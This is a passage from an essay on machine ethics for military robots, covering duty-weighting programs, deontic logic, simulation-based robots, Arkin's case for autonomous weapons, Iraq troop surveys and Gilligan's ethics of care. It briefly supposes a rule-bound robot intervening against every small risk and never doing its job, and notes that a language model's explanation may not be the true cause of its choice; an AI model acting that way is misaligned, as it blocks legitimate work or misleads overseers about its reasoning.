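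W.D. represents an action by how far it satisfies or violates each duty. It multiplies each of these values by the weight of the duty and adds up the results. When a person rejects the program's verdict, it adjusts the weights. For the marine, someone might enter the following values, on a scale from −2 (serious violation) to 2 (full satisfaction), and 0 for the other four duties:

| Duty | Robot stops | Robot carries on |
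|---|---|---|
| Keep promises (deliver the medicine on time) | −1 | 1 |
| Do good | 2 | −1 |
| Avoid harm (traction hurts) | −1 | 0 |

With equal weights, both options score 0. If a person tells the program that the robot should stop, it can raise the weight of doing good to 1.5, and stopping then wins by 1 to −0.5. But Ross thought that avoiding harm was a stronger duty than doing good, which is why we may not kill one person to save five. If the duty to avoid harm had a weight of 2 and the others stayed at 1, the robot would carry on, by 0 to −1, and leave a man to die because saving him would hurt him. The higher weight is plausible when one person suffers to benefit others, but absurd when the pain is for the sufferer's own good.

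Anderson and colleagues concluded that simple weights cannot express how duties relate to one another. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons describe an alternative they took from the philosopher John Rawls, who moved back and forth between principles and judgements about cases until the two agreed. Their next program, MedEthEx, learns a principle from cases on which ethicists agree. In every case, a patient refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. In the first training case, a man's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The right answer is to accept his decision because it is fully his own.

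The program needed only four such cases for this dilemma, which has three duties and 18 possible combinations of values. The same four cases with the actions swapped served as examples of wrong answers. The program used inductive logic programming, which searches for the least specific logical rule that fits every example. Under the rule it found, the health worker should try again only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or lose a large benefit. Unlike a table of weights, this rule makes one duty conditional on another, and a doctor can read it and disagree with it. Discover reported that the Andersons later used the approach in a toddler-sized robot that reminds older people to take their medicine.

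The results are impressive for so little data, but an expert had already chosen the relevant duties and judged how seriously each action violated them. The program can also learn only from cases on which experts agree. The Andersons chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more often there than in other fields, and there is probably less agreement about war.

### Proving that an action is permitted

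Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, wants robots to act only on what they can prove. He uses deontic logic, which treats "obligatory" and "permitted" as operators on statements, much as ordinary logic treats "not". Deontic logic needs only one basic term, from which the others can be defined. *Prohibitions in Machines Ethics* explains that if we start with "right", we can define an action as wrong if it is not right, and as obligatory if it is not right to leave it undone. Logicians usually start with obligation. If $Oa$ means that $a$ is obligatory, then $a$ is forbidden if $O\neg a$ and permitted if $\neg O\neg a$.

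An engineer writes an ethical code as axioms in a formal logic and adds facts about the situation. A theorem prover then searches for a proof that the robot's proposed action is permitted, and the robot acts only if the prover finds one. In 2006 Bringsjord and two colleagues also proposed that robots should perform every obligatory action they can, and that they should be able to explain their proofs in ordinary English. Such a proof is better evidence than a score, because an inspector can check every step. But the proof does not determine which moral theory the robot follows. The logic in their demonstration derived obligations from the values of outcomes, so its content was partly utilitarian.

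The marine causes trouble for a simple version of this method. Let $d$ mean that the robot delivers the medicine on time and $t$ that it treats the marine. Its orders give it $Od$, and a rule about helping the wounded gives it $Ot$. In standard deontic logic, two obligations combine into one:

$$Od\wedge Ot \;\Rightarrow\; O(d\wedge t).$$

But the robot cannot do both, and in the same logic nothing impossible is obligatory, so $\neg O(d\wedge t)$ also follows and the code contradicts itself. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot could prove that it may abandon both the marine and the hospital.

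Logicians have built systems that tolerate conflicting duties, but someone still has to rank the duties or write in exceptions. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that if a machine must follow a rule strictly, its programmers have to amend the rule for every exception, which makes the rule extremely long. The robot might have to deliver the medicine unless it meets someone who will die without its help, except when more people will die at the hospital, and so on.

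### Simulating the next move

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, built a robot that uses very little ethical theory and relies mostly on predicting the consequences of its actions. Before it moves, the robot simulates itself and its surroundings for each action it could take. It scores the predicted results by how dangerous they are and picks the safest, putting the safety of humans before its own. In experiments that Winfield and his colleagues reported in 2014, small wheeled robots stood in for humans and headed for a hole in the floor. When a single "human" was in danger, the robot reliably moved to block its path.

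When two were in danger, the robot kept recalculating as they moved and often switched from one to the other. In 14 of 33 trials, it saved neither. A rule for sticking to a choice might prevent this. The method also doesn't specify how to score the results. In the marine's case, a simulation could predict how long he would survive and how late the medicine would arrive. To weigh one against the other, the robot would need something like Jeremy's sum or Ross's duties.

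### What the Navy's advisers recommended

In 2008, Lin and colleagues compared the main methods for the US Navy and found serious faults in both rules and learning. Their example of rules was the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which says that a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. To obey this law, a robot would need to know that a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier was not attacking him. It might also have to intervene against every small risk to anyone nearby, and so never do its actual job. The law is also useless for a robot that must sometimes kill.

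Lin and colleagues also gave an "apparently conclusive" reason against deontology. They argued that a military robot can't be a moral agent in Kant's sense because it must accept its commander's goals instead of choosing its own, which would leave only the commander's ethics to discuss. This argument seems weak. A rule against shooting prisoners can restrain a machine even if it isn't a Kantian agent, and Lin and colleagues went on to recommend programming robots with the laws of war.

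Their objections to utilitarianism are more familiar. No computer can work out all the effects of an action, and a robot might still be calculating after the time to act has passed. Utilitarianism could also justify executing an innocent person to prevent a riot.

Lin and colleagues thought that machine learning worked best with one clear goal, which soldiers rarely have. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, also give no reasons for what they do. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that programmers simulate a child's mind and then educate it. Lin and colleagues mentioned that educators have based courses for children on psychologists' theories of moral development, including one by Carol Gilligan, whose work the comparison doesn't otherwise use. They said a robot might one day take a similar course, but they judged the learning methods of 2008 far too weak for this.

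They recommended a hybrid of fixed rules and learning, and thought virtue ethics was perhaps the most viable way to combine the two. A robot would learn good habits from many examples, and a written account of the virtues would let people check its actions and get explanations for them. They thought designers should give the robot only a partial character and keep it out of situations that character could not handle. They saw obedience to the laws of war as only a stopgap until such a robot was possible. They also wanted robots to be tested rigorously and introduced gradually.

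Lin and colleagues reject a robot that is altruistic towards everyone, because a military robot must combine fierceness towards enemies with "a gentle kindness towards comrades". This takes some account of relationships between people, even if only as friend or foe. But it leaves open what counts as a virtue in a robot built for war. Lin and colleagues concede that lacking a conscience might count as a virtue in a hitman if one looks only at his job, but they reply that a true virtue must also serve human life as a whole. They don't explain how an engineer would program a robot to have such a virtue.

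### The 2014 grant

In May 2014 the Office of Naval Research announced the Navy's next large investment, $7.5 million over five years for researchers at Tufts, Rensselaer, Brown, Yale and Georgetown to study human morality as well as robots (Tucker, *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*). Paul Bello, who directed the office's cognitive science programme, said that even unarmed robots might have to make moral decisions, such as whom to evacuate first after a disaster. He expected most uses to be in rescue and medicine but would not rule out robots in combat zones.

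*Teaching robots right from wrong* describes a research team's plan to find out what human moral competence consists of, turn the results into a formal model whose correctness others could verify, and build this model into an existing robot architecture so that moral reasoning could override a planned action. The team would then put robots into dilemmas with people and test whether the robots could explain their decisions acceptably. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts, who led the project, defined moral competence roughly as the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about the laws and conventions on which people tend to agree. A robot can be competent by that definition without holding any particular moral theory.

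Bringsjord's part was a two-stage check. Every decision would pass through a very fast ethical test in a simple logic. If that test revealed a harder problem, the robot would reason more slowly, in logics that his team would invent for the purpose. He argued that no finite set of rules could anticipate every situation. Deeper reasoning helps with this because it can draw conclusions that nobody wrote down, but it still starts from premises that people supplied. If none of those premises ranks the marine against the hospital, more reasoning will not produce a ranking.

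Scheutz and the psychologist Bertram Malle of Brown worked on a different source of premises, a community's existing norms. Researchers show people pictures of familiar places, such as a library, and ask what one should or should not do there. The answers give the robot norms for each place and a measure of how much people agree on them, so it can treat silence as a firm rule in a library but not expect it on a jogging path. For the medicine robot, researchers could ask marines and medics what they would expect of it. This would capture much that Jeremy leaves out, including what comrades expect of one another. But a common norm can still be wrong, and soldiers' norms about enemy civilians may be among the worst to copy.

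In 2015 Scheutz's group demonstrated a small robot that could refuse an order and say why. When told to walk forward off the edge of a table, it refused because this was unsafe, but it obeyed once the person promised to catch it. It also checked whether the person had the authority to give certain orders, a modest example of a working robot taking a relationship into account.

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues also asked people about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards one. People expected a robot to sacrifice the one person more often than they expected it of a human, and blamed the robot more than the human if it did not. So the public may want robots to be more utilitarian than people, at least in a short written dilemma.

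Sharkey was unimpressed when the Navy announced the grant. He told Tucker that a robot with some rules of ethics "won't really care", because it cannot understand others or know what suffering is. But he thought scheduling help for wounded soldiers was a good example, and objected mainly to extending such a system to weapons. His position therefore seems to allow that a machine can do some morally important work without caring.

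### Rewards and written principles

Since then, machine learning has become far more powerful than anything Lin and colleagues could assess. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions, usually in a simulation, and comes to prefer those that bring a high reward. Engineers can add a moral term:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,m(s,a).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task when the program takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $m$ measures how wrong the action is, and $\lambda$ sets how much that wrongness counts. Suppose the medicine robot gets 10 points for delivering on time and nothing for arriving late, and passing a dying marine has a wrongness of 1. With $\lambda=8$, passing him scores 2 points and the robot learns to drive on, but with $\lambda=12$, passing him scores $-2$ and it learns to stop. Because the moral term is only subtracted from the reward, a large enough reward for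 the task will always outweigh it. A hard constraint like those in the governor forbids the action however large the reward is.

In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested a related method in 25 text adventure games, after labelling the actions in them for their moral character. They used a language model's judgements to steer the game-playing program away from actions that seemed wrong. The program behaved less immorally and played about as well as it did without the steering. But text games are very different from a battlefield, and the method depended on the quality of the language model's judgements.

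Developers of language models now train them on principles written in ordinary English. In constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, a model writes an answer, then criticises and revises it according to a written principle. The developers train the model on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and the developers use its preferences to set the reward for reinforcement learning. This is close to the hybrid that Lin and colleagues wanted, because people write the principles and the machine learns how to apply them.

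Such a model can discuss the marine, the patients and the promise to the hospital without a table of values, and it can take account of details that nobody planned for. This makes it much less rigid than the older programs, but nobody can point to the line of code that decided the case. The model's explanation may sound sensible without being the actual cause of its choice, whereas a proof or a blocked prohibition shows exactly which premise was responsible.

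### DARPA's programmes

In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called In the Moment that addresses whose judgement such a machine should follow. It deals with decisions on which trusted experts disagree, especially whom to treat first when there are many casualties. The programme aims to match the people who would otherwise decide, rather than find the one right answer. Researchers try to identify the attributes that explain an expert's choices, measure how closely an algorithm matches them and study whether people would then delegate decisions to it.

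A team working on the programme at the software company Kitware built a set of 62 triage scenarios around six such attributes. One is moral desert, roughly whether a casualty's own conduct should affect their priority for treatment. The team reported in 2024 that it could steer language models towards a given attribute by describing it in the prompt. With this method, two medics who disagree about the marine could each have a machine set to match their own judgement. That may well increase trust, but it doesn't settle which medic is right.

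DARPA's other programme, ASIMOV, aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Arkin's scheme for grading weapons has a similar purpose. Tolmeijer and colleagues explain that such benchmarks are hard to build because people disagree about the standard for a moral machine, whereas a thermostat is good if it turns on the heating at the right temperature. Before a benchmark could grade the medicine robot, the benchmark's designers would have to decide whether the robot ought to stop.

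## The case for robots that calculate

One way to avoid the problem of benchmarks is to compare a robot with the soldier it would replace. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin is convinced that a robot could behave better in battle than people can, though he does not expect it to behave perfectly. On this view, the machine's lack of care for anyone in particular is an advantage, because it also lacks hatred and fear.

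### The soldier as the standard

The argument has five steps:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, even after training in them.
2. Many of these crimes come from fear, anger, frustration and the wish to avenge dead comrades.
3. A robot need not have any of these feelings, and it need not protect itself.
4. So a robot that recognised lawful targets at least as well as a soldier does would break the rules less often.
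5. Fewer violations would mean fewer dead civilians, so such a robot is worth building even if it sometimes kills the wrong person.

Arkin supports the third and fourth steps with six advantages that he expects future robots to have. A robot can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, because its commander can accept losing it. It can have sensors that people lack, such as radar that works through walls. It can work without anger or panic. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. (Arkin's example is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.) It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. A robot that worked alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and they might behave better because it was there.

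Only some of these advantages depend on autonomy. A remotely flown drone is just as expendable, its operator can use the same sensors, and an unarmed robot could report crimes. That leaves speed, calm and freedom from stubborn beliefs. The last is uncertain, because a program can also misread a situation that differs from its training examples.

The second step has a weakness too. Arkin borrows Hugo Slim's list of reasons why people kill civilians, a subject on which Slim has written a book. The list includes revenge and recklessness, but also utility (the killing helps to win the war), punishment to make a population obey, and the sacrifice of some groups for a greater good. Arkin writes that all these forms of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence and will probably remain so. This seems wrong for the last three, because a program that weighed only costs and benefits could arrive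 at them without anger. Arkin's own robot has a list of prohibitions that stops it from doing so. His argument is therefore much stronger for machines that obey hard constraints than for machines that only add up harm.

Calm also has a drawback. Arkin cites a study of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since disputed the figure. Arkin lists this low rate of firing among human failings, as a lack of "offensive spirit". But if soldiers really were that reluctant to shoot, their reluctance saved lives on the other side, and a robot would not share it.

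### What soldiers told the Army

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers' conduct is a survey from Iraq. Army mental health experts questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006, as Harben reports in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007). Officials chose the units that had seen the most combat, according to HuffPost. The survey was the fourth of its kind in the war and the first to include questions about battlefield ethics. These are some of the answers that Arkin quotes, with exact figures on torture from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*:

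| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

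Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. About 10% said they had needlessly damaged Iraqi property or needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant. Those with high levels of anger or combat experience were nearly twice as likely to say so. Violations were also more common among troops who had lost a member of their team, which fits Arkin's claim about revenge.

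Published figures differ on how many soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports only 44%, whereas Arkin's figure implies 55%. The reason for the difference is unclear. By either figure, a large share of soldiers would not commit to reporting a very serious crime.

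These anonymous answers are decent evidence that abuse happened in the units surveyed, because few people would invent offences of their own. They are much weaker evidence of how common it was. Some respondents presumably kept quiet, which would make the figures too low, while the choice of hard-fighting units probably makes them too high for the force as a whole. The questions about damage and violence also left respondents to decide which acts were "not necessary". And someone who approves of torture has not necessarily tortured anyone. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. The survey could not establish that, and one respondent in ten admitted to some mistreatment.

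A bigger problem for Arkin is that respondents admitted largely to insults, kicks and broken property, presumably mostly during searches and at checkpoints, while the ethical governor controls only the decision to fire. None of the findings he quotes is a rate of unlawful killing by the troops surveyed, so they provide no baseline for judging whether his robot would do better.

The surveys also led a commander to try a much cheaper remedy than robots. In the winter of 2007–08, officers and sergeants in Iraq spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing film clips with their troops, including a scene from *Platoon* in which soldiers attack villagers in a rage. In one brigade, Warner and colleagues compared the answers of 397 soldiers before the training with those of 421 soldiers about three months after it. The share who reported needless damage to property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share who said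 they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant rose from 41.6% to 64.4%. The share who said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, but that difference could be due to chance.

The study had no randomised control group, and soldiers who had recently heard what their leaders expected may have given the expected answers. But the second group had seen more combat in several respects, which should have made its conduct worse. If even half of the improvement is real, the standard of human conduct in Arkin's comparison can rise considerably.

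Another of their results supports Arkin's argument. Soldiers with symptoms of post-traumatic stress had about four times the odds of having mistreated noncombatants, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for combat experience and other factors. Combat experience remained a strong predictor. Each additional point on a 45-point scale of combat experience raised the odds by about 7%, so ten points nearly doubled them. This suggests that heavy fighting makes ordinary soldiers behave worse, and that the problem is not confined to a few disturbed individuals.

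### A duty to reduce risk

Armies might have a duty to use robots even if robots were no better than soldiers at keeping the rules. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended remotely piloted drones with a principle of unnecessary risk. Roughly, a state should not expose its soldiers to an avoidable risk of death. An army acting justly should therefore replace a crewed aircraft with a drone if it can do so without a significant loss of capability. Bomb disposal is the easiest case to accept, since hardly anyone thinks a soldier should approach a bomb if a machine could do it instead.

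Strawser did not extend this conclusion to autonomous weapons, because he thought the objections to them were strong enough to override the principle. The philosopher Erich Riesen disagrees in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA. He points out that a drone pilot in Nevada is safe from enemy fire but can still suffer from depression or guilt, and can become culpable for a wrongful death. Riesen therefore extends the principle to psychological and moral risk. He concludes that states ought to use autonomous weapons once they follow the laws of war as well as the average human-operated system does. This standard is lower than Arkin's, because the machine only has to match people.

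The idea of moral risk is the most original part of the argument, and the most doubtful. Riesen imagines a strike that would kill three important terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of eleven people votes. Even if both are equally likely to decide correctly, Riesen prefers the panel because it spreads the blame. He thinks that culpability is like pain, in that its badness for a person grows faster than its amount. Suppose, for illustration, that bearing an amount $c$ of culpability has a badness of $c^2$. If eleven people share it equally, the total badness is

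$$11\left(\frac{c}{11}\right)^2=\frac{c^2}{11},$$

or one eleventh of what the commander would bear alone. Riesen expects autonomous weapons to spread blame in a similar way, among designers, testers, regulators and officers.

The arithmetic is correct, but blame may not divide like this. If eleven people knowingly agree to a wrongful killing, each may be about as guilty as the commander would have been. People who expect less blame may also take less care. Riesen accepts that this could happen with drone pilots but replies that it cannot change how an autonomous weapon behaves. Expecting less blame could still change how carefully people design the weapon and how readily they launch it.

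Strawser's principle protects an army's own soldiers, whereas a utilitarian would count everyone's risk equally. Riesen's second argument, which covers civilians and enemy fighters, is that armies should use nonlethal force when it would achieve their aim without unnecessary risk to their troops. That is rarely possible for human soldiers, but a robot can take the risk instead. The engineer John Canning hoped for a "dream machine" that would target weapons instead of people. A villager who kept a rifle for protection would then lose only the rifle, whereas a frightened soldier might have killed him. Riesen acknowledges that remote-controlled robots could do this too, so the argument mainly supports removing people from danger.

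Riesen also answers the objection that machines lack moral judgement. In his view, an autonomous weapon is not a moral agent and does not need such judgement. It carries out decisions that people have made in advance, for example about what counts as surrender, and only testing can show whether it does so reliably. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know without testing whether such weapons are reliable. It also means that there is no duty to use them until they have passed the tests.

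### What people expect of a robot

Defenders of calculating robots can also appeal to public opinion. In the two online experiments with the runaway mine train, which had 316 participants in total, people expected a robot to make the sacrifice more than they expected a human to. Most thought a human was also permitted to make it, but they blamed a human more for making it than for doing nothing.

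Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison in *Which robot am I thinking about*. Participants again blamed humans more for acting than for not acting, and robots more for not acting. But the contrast appeared only when the robot looked mechanical, not when it looked human. In an earlier experiment, where one person's death was the means of saving the others, participants judged the sacrifice worse than inaction for both the human and the robot.

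*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) moved the question to a military setting. In three survey studies, people read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence that had to decide whether to fire a missile at a terrorist compound. Firing would risk a child's life, and cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. Only 51% of participants were comfortable judging the autonomous drone in moral terms, compared with 72% for the artificial intelligence. Among those willing to judge a machine, more than 80% said that it should fire, and participants said the same about the human pilot.

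So the military study does not show that people want machines to be more utilitarian than humans. Participants did, however, blame humans and machines differently. Malle and colleagues suggest that people more readily see a pilot than a machine as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that can justify the decision.

Scheutz and Malle want results like these to inform the requirements for robots that may take or save lives, so that people will find the robots' actions acceptable. This is sensible, but people can accept things that are wrong, and they may expect a robot to count lives only because that is how they imagine machines. If making the robot look more human is enough to change a verdict, the verdict probably doesn't reflect anything morally important. The participants were also judging a story from a safe distance, and people who live near the compound might well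 answer differently.

### Real soldiers and future robots

Critics object that Arkin compares real soldiers with imaginary robots, and he largely admits this. He lists target recognition among the "daunting problems remaining" and writes that it is too early to say whether the project will succeed. His conclusion depends on that success, so it gives a reason to do the research but does not show that any existing weapon is safe to use.

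A fair comparison would also give the human the benefit of future technology. A well-trained operator could have the robot's sensors and a governor that can block a shot but never take one. The governor would prevent the operator from bombing a hospital in a rage. To do better than this operator, an autonomous weapon would have to be superior in the cases that the rules don't settle, where it looks weakest. It would still have an advantage when there is no time for a human decision or when the enemy has jammed the radio link.

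The other main reply is that weapons that kill fewer civilians per strike can still kill more in total if the army carries out more strikes. Suppose that 100 strikes by human crews kill two civilians each on average, and that autonomous weapons halve this to one. The autonomous weapons then save lives only if the army carries out fewer than 200 strikes. A weapon that spares soldiers may also make it politically easier to start a war.

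Riesen answers that this objection applies to every technology that makes fighting safer, and that critics must show why autonomous weapons would be different. One difference is that a remotely piloted drone needs a crew, so the number of trained people limits the number of attacks, whereas one person might launch many autonomous weapons. Arkin supports autonomy by quoting a prediction that future weapons will be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for humans to direct, but this is also a reason to expect more strikes. More strikes might still be justified if they ended a just war sooner, so the objection isn't decisive, but it does show that judging these weapons requires looking at more than deaths per strike.

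### Evidence from recent wars

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike near Kabul airport killed ten people, all civilians, as the Pentagon later admitted. *Above the law* (2023), an article on drones and the law of armed conflict, begins with this strike and discusses the cognitive biases of people who interpret aerial images. The case supports Arkin's point about scenario fulfilment, because commanders expected another attack after a bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport three days earlier. But it also shows that removing the crew from danger is not enough to prevent such mistakes. An autonomous weapon would have relied on much the same images, and someone would have had to specify in advance what a car bomber looks like.

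The effect of autonomy itself is harder to determine. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) argues, against Arkin's view, that these weapons remove moral restraint. Only one of its two case studies involves intense use of autonomous or similar systems, and these are mainly decision-support systems, which give people information or advice. If many civilians die in such a campaign, the cause may be the software, the people who approve its suggestions too quickly, or the number of deaths their commanders will accept.

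Technical success is also different from restraint. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, today's battlefields provide evidence that artificial intelligence can do the analytic part of a decision to use lethal force, but whether it can also apply moral constraints is an open question. For example, even if the self-steering drones in Ukraine have a high hit rate, they might not spare people who surrender. We could also learn little about a strike in a crowded city from results on a front line that most civilians have left.

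A better test of Arkin's claim would compare autonomous and human-controlled strikes on similar targets in similar places. It would have to count strikes as well as deaths, and include the times each system held fire.

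## Carol Gilligan's ethics of care

Comparing weapons by strikes and deaths makes sense only if people already agree on what the moral problem is. Carol Gilligan, the psychologist whose research led to the ethics of care, argued that two people can hear the same story and find different moral problems in it. Her work began as a dispute over how to measure moral development. She thought psychologists had mistaken one way of seeing moral problems for moral maturity itself.

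### Kohlberg's stages and the case of Heinz

In the early 1970s Gilligan taught part-time at Harvard, where she had worked with the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. He believed that moral judgement develops through six stages in a fixed order, though many people never reach the last ones. Gilligan (1985), in *In a Different Voice*, a reprint of her essay of 1977, describes them roughly as follows:

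| Level | Stage | What a person at this stage goes by |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Obedience and avoiding punishment |
| | 2 | One's own needs and advantage |
| Conventional | 3 | Helping and pleasing others, and their approval |
| | 4 | Law and order |
| Postconventional | 5 | A social contract |
| | 6 | Universal ethical principles |

Someone at the top judges by principles of justice that apply to everyone, whatever that person's own needs or society's customs happen to be.

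To find a person's stage, Kohlberg's interviewers told stories in which moral norms conflict. In the best known, Heinz's wife is dying, and a druggist charges far more than Heinz can pay for a drug that could save her and refuses to lower the price. The interviewers asked whether Heinz should steal the drug. The stage depends on the reasons people give, not on whether they say yes or no. For example, someone who says that Heinz would end up in prison is reasoning at stage 1, while someone who says that society would collapse if everyone broke the law for a good cause is reasoning at stage 4.

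Kohlberg derived the stages from a long-term study whose participants were all male. When he and others applied the scale to women and girls, many seemed to stop at stage 3. In a study of high-school students that Gilligan published with Kohlberg and two colleagues in 1971, most girls were at stage 3, while boys were more often at stage 4. Kohlberg thought that women would go further once they faced problems beyond their personal relationships. Gilligan found it paradoxical that people praised women for their sensitivity to others' needs while the scale counted it as a sign of immaturity. She suspected that the scale was at fault.

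### Jake and Amy

Gilligan's most famous example comes from her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*. The second chapter, later reprinted in a law review as *Images of Relationship* (Gilligan, 2005), compares the answers of two bright eleven-year-olds in the same class.

Jake was sure that Heinz should steal the drug, whether or not Heinz loved his wife. He said that a life is worth more than money, because the druggist can earn another thousand dollars from rich patients but Heinz can't get his wife back. He thought that a judge would probably agree, since laws "have mistakes". Jake called the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans", and he deduced the answer from the principle that life comes before property, rather than adding up everyone's well-being as a utilitarian would.

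Amy thought Heinz shouldn't steal the drug, but that his wife shouldn't die either. She suggested that he might be able to borrow the money. If he went to prison and his wife fell ill again, nobody would be there to get her more of the drug. Amy said Heinz and the druggist should talk, and she assumed the druggist would let Heinz pay later once he saw what would happen to Heinz's wife. The interviewer kept repeating the questions as if Amy had got them wrong, and her answers became shorter and less confident.

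On Kohlberg's scale, Jake scored between stages 3 and 4 and Amy between stages 2 and 3. Gilligan argues that Amy was answering a different question. The interviewer wanted to know whether Heinz should act, while Amy assumed he must do something for his wife and asked whether stealing was the right thing to do. Amy thought the druggist was wrong not to respond to someone he could save, and that a good solution would let Heinz, his wife and the druggist go on living with one another. Gilligan describes Jake's moral world as a hierarchy and Amy's as a web.

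It is fair to object that Amy's answer to the test changes the story, because Kohlberg had stipulated that the druggist refuses, and some real choices have no third option. Still, a real Heinz would be foolish not to ask about a loan, or about who would look after his wife while he was in prison.

The care perspective does not require Amy's answer either. Claire, a student Gilligan's team interviewed in college and again at 27, also blamed the druggist for failing to respond, but she thought Heinz should steal the drug because his wife needed help and he was in a position to give it. She said he should do so even if he did not love his wife, and she counted strangers among the people we are connected to. Amy also thought Heinz should try to save a stranger who had nobody else. So neither believed that we owe help only to people we love, although Amy did think closeness affects how much we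 should give up for someone.

Claire scored lower on Kohlberg's scale in the second interview than in the first because she had begun to judge laws by whom they protect. She had taken Kohlberg's course and had already suspected that he would see regression in what felt to her like growth.

### Twenty-nine women and a real decision

Gilligan wanted to know how people think when they will have to live with the result of their decision. In 1973, after the US Supreme Court legalised abortion in Roe v. Wade, she and a graduate student, Mary Belenky, began to interview pregnant women who were considering an abortion, as Gilligan recalls in *Disrupting the Story* (2020). Her 1977 essay covers 29 women of different ages, races and social classes, recruited through counselling services. Twenty-one chose abortion, four decided to have the baby, one miscarried and three were still undecided. The interviewers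 asked each woman about her decision, the people it affected and how she saw herself, and then gave her three of Kohlberg's standard dilemmas.

Unlike Amy, these women could seldom hope for a solution that hurt nobody. A nineteen-year-old said she had to choose between hurting herself and hurting the people around her. The women spoke mainly of selfishness and responsibility, whereas the men in Kohlberg's study had spoken of rights. Gilligan sorted the women's answers into three levels, with a transition between each level and the next.

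At the first level, a woman thinks about her own survival. An eighteen-year-old said that there was no right decision and that she simply didn't want the baby. The first transition begins when a woman criticises this outlook as selfish. A lonely seventeen-year-old had liked the idea of having a baby to look after, until she thought about the responsibility and decided her wish was selfish and unrealistic.

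At the second level, being good means sacrificing oneself. A twenty-five-year-old had an abortion she did not want, for the sake of her lover and his wife and children. Afterwards she was angry with him, although she admitted that the decision had been hers. Gilligan thinks this is the typical weakness of the second level. The woman cares for others but not for herself and avoids responsibility for her choice, and her resentment then harms the relationship she meant to protect.

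In the second transition, women ask whether they may count their own needs, and find that they must first be honest about what those needs are. One Catholic woman had become pregnant again two months after her first child was born. She admitted to herself that she believed abortion takes a life, but also that she believed she could not be "so morally strict as to hurt three other people", meaning her husband, her son and herself.

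At the third level, nonviolence becomes a principle. A woman at this level believes she should avoid hurting anyone, including herself, and takes responsibility when some hurt is unavoidable. She sees care as a universal obligation and herself and others as moral equals. This makes Gilligan's highest level more like Kohlberg's than the contrast between Jake and Amy suggests, but unlike Kohlberg's, it still requires a person to work out in each case who will be hurt and how.

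The interviews are weak evidence for a sequence of development. Gilligan compared different women at one time instead of following the same women from level to level, and she wrote that only long-term studies could confirm the order. She also noted that she had compared women facing a real decision with males answering hypothetical questions. Any difference might therefore come from the situation rather than from sex. Her levels are best read as a careful description of how these women reasoned.

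### What the care perspective claims

Kohlberg's theory begins with separate individuals who need fair rules to keep them from harming one another, while the care perspective begins with people who already depend on one another. Everyone starts life in someone else's care, and most people need care again when they are ill or old. When the interviewer asked Jake and Amy what responsibility means, Jake gave the example of not throwing a rock at a window, because someone would have to pay for the window. Amy said it means that other people are counting on you to do something. If we think only of Jake's kind of responsibility, we may overlook the wrong of abandoning someone who needs us.

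The care perspective also holds that we learn what is right partly by paying close attention to a particular person. One woman told Gilligan that the only way she knew to make a moral decision was "to try to be as awake as possible". Suppose a patient refuses to eat, and his nurse notices that he is ashamed of being spoon-fed. She has learned something about what she ought to do. She would not have learned it from a rule about feeding patients, and if she had not been paying attention, she would not have known there was anything to find out.

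If this is right, abstraction is risky because it can remove the facts that matter. Women in the study often asked for information that the Heinz story leaves out. One of them inferred that Heinz was poor and thought about what prison would do to a man with so little money and power. Gilligan accepts that stripped-down cases help psychologists isolate principles of justice, but she objects that they also remove the suffering and social injustice behind the dilemma. She criticizes even Gandhi, whom Kohlberg mentioned as an example of stage 6. Gandhi preached nonviolence but bullied his wife in the name of truth, and Gilligan saw in this a "blind willingness to sacrifice people to truth".

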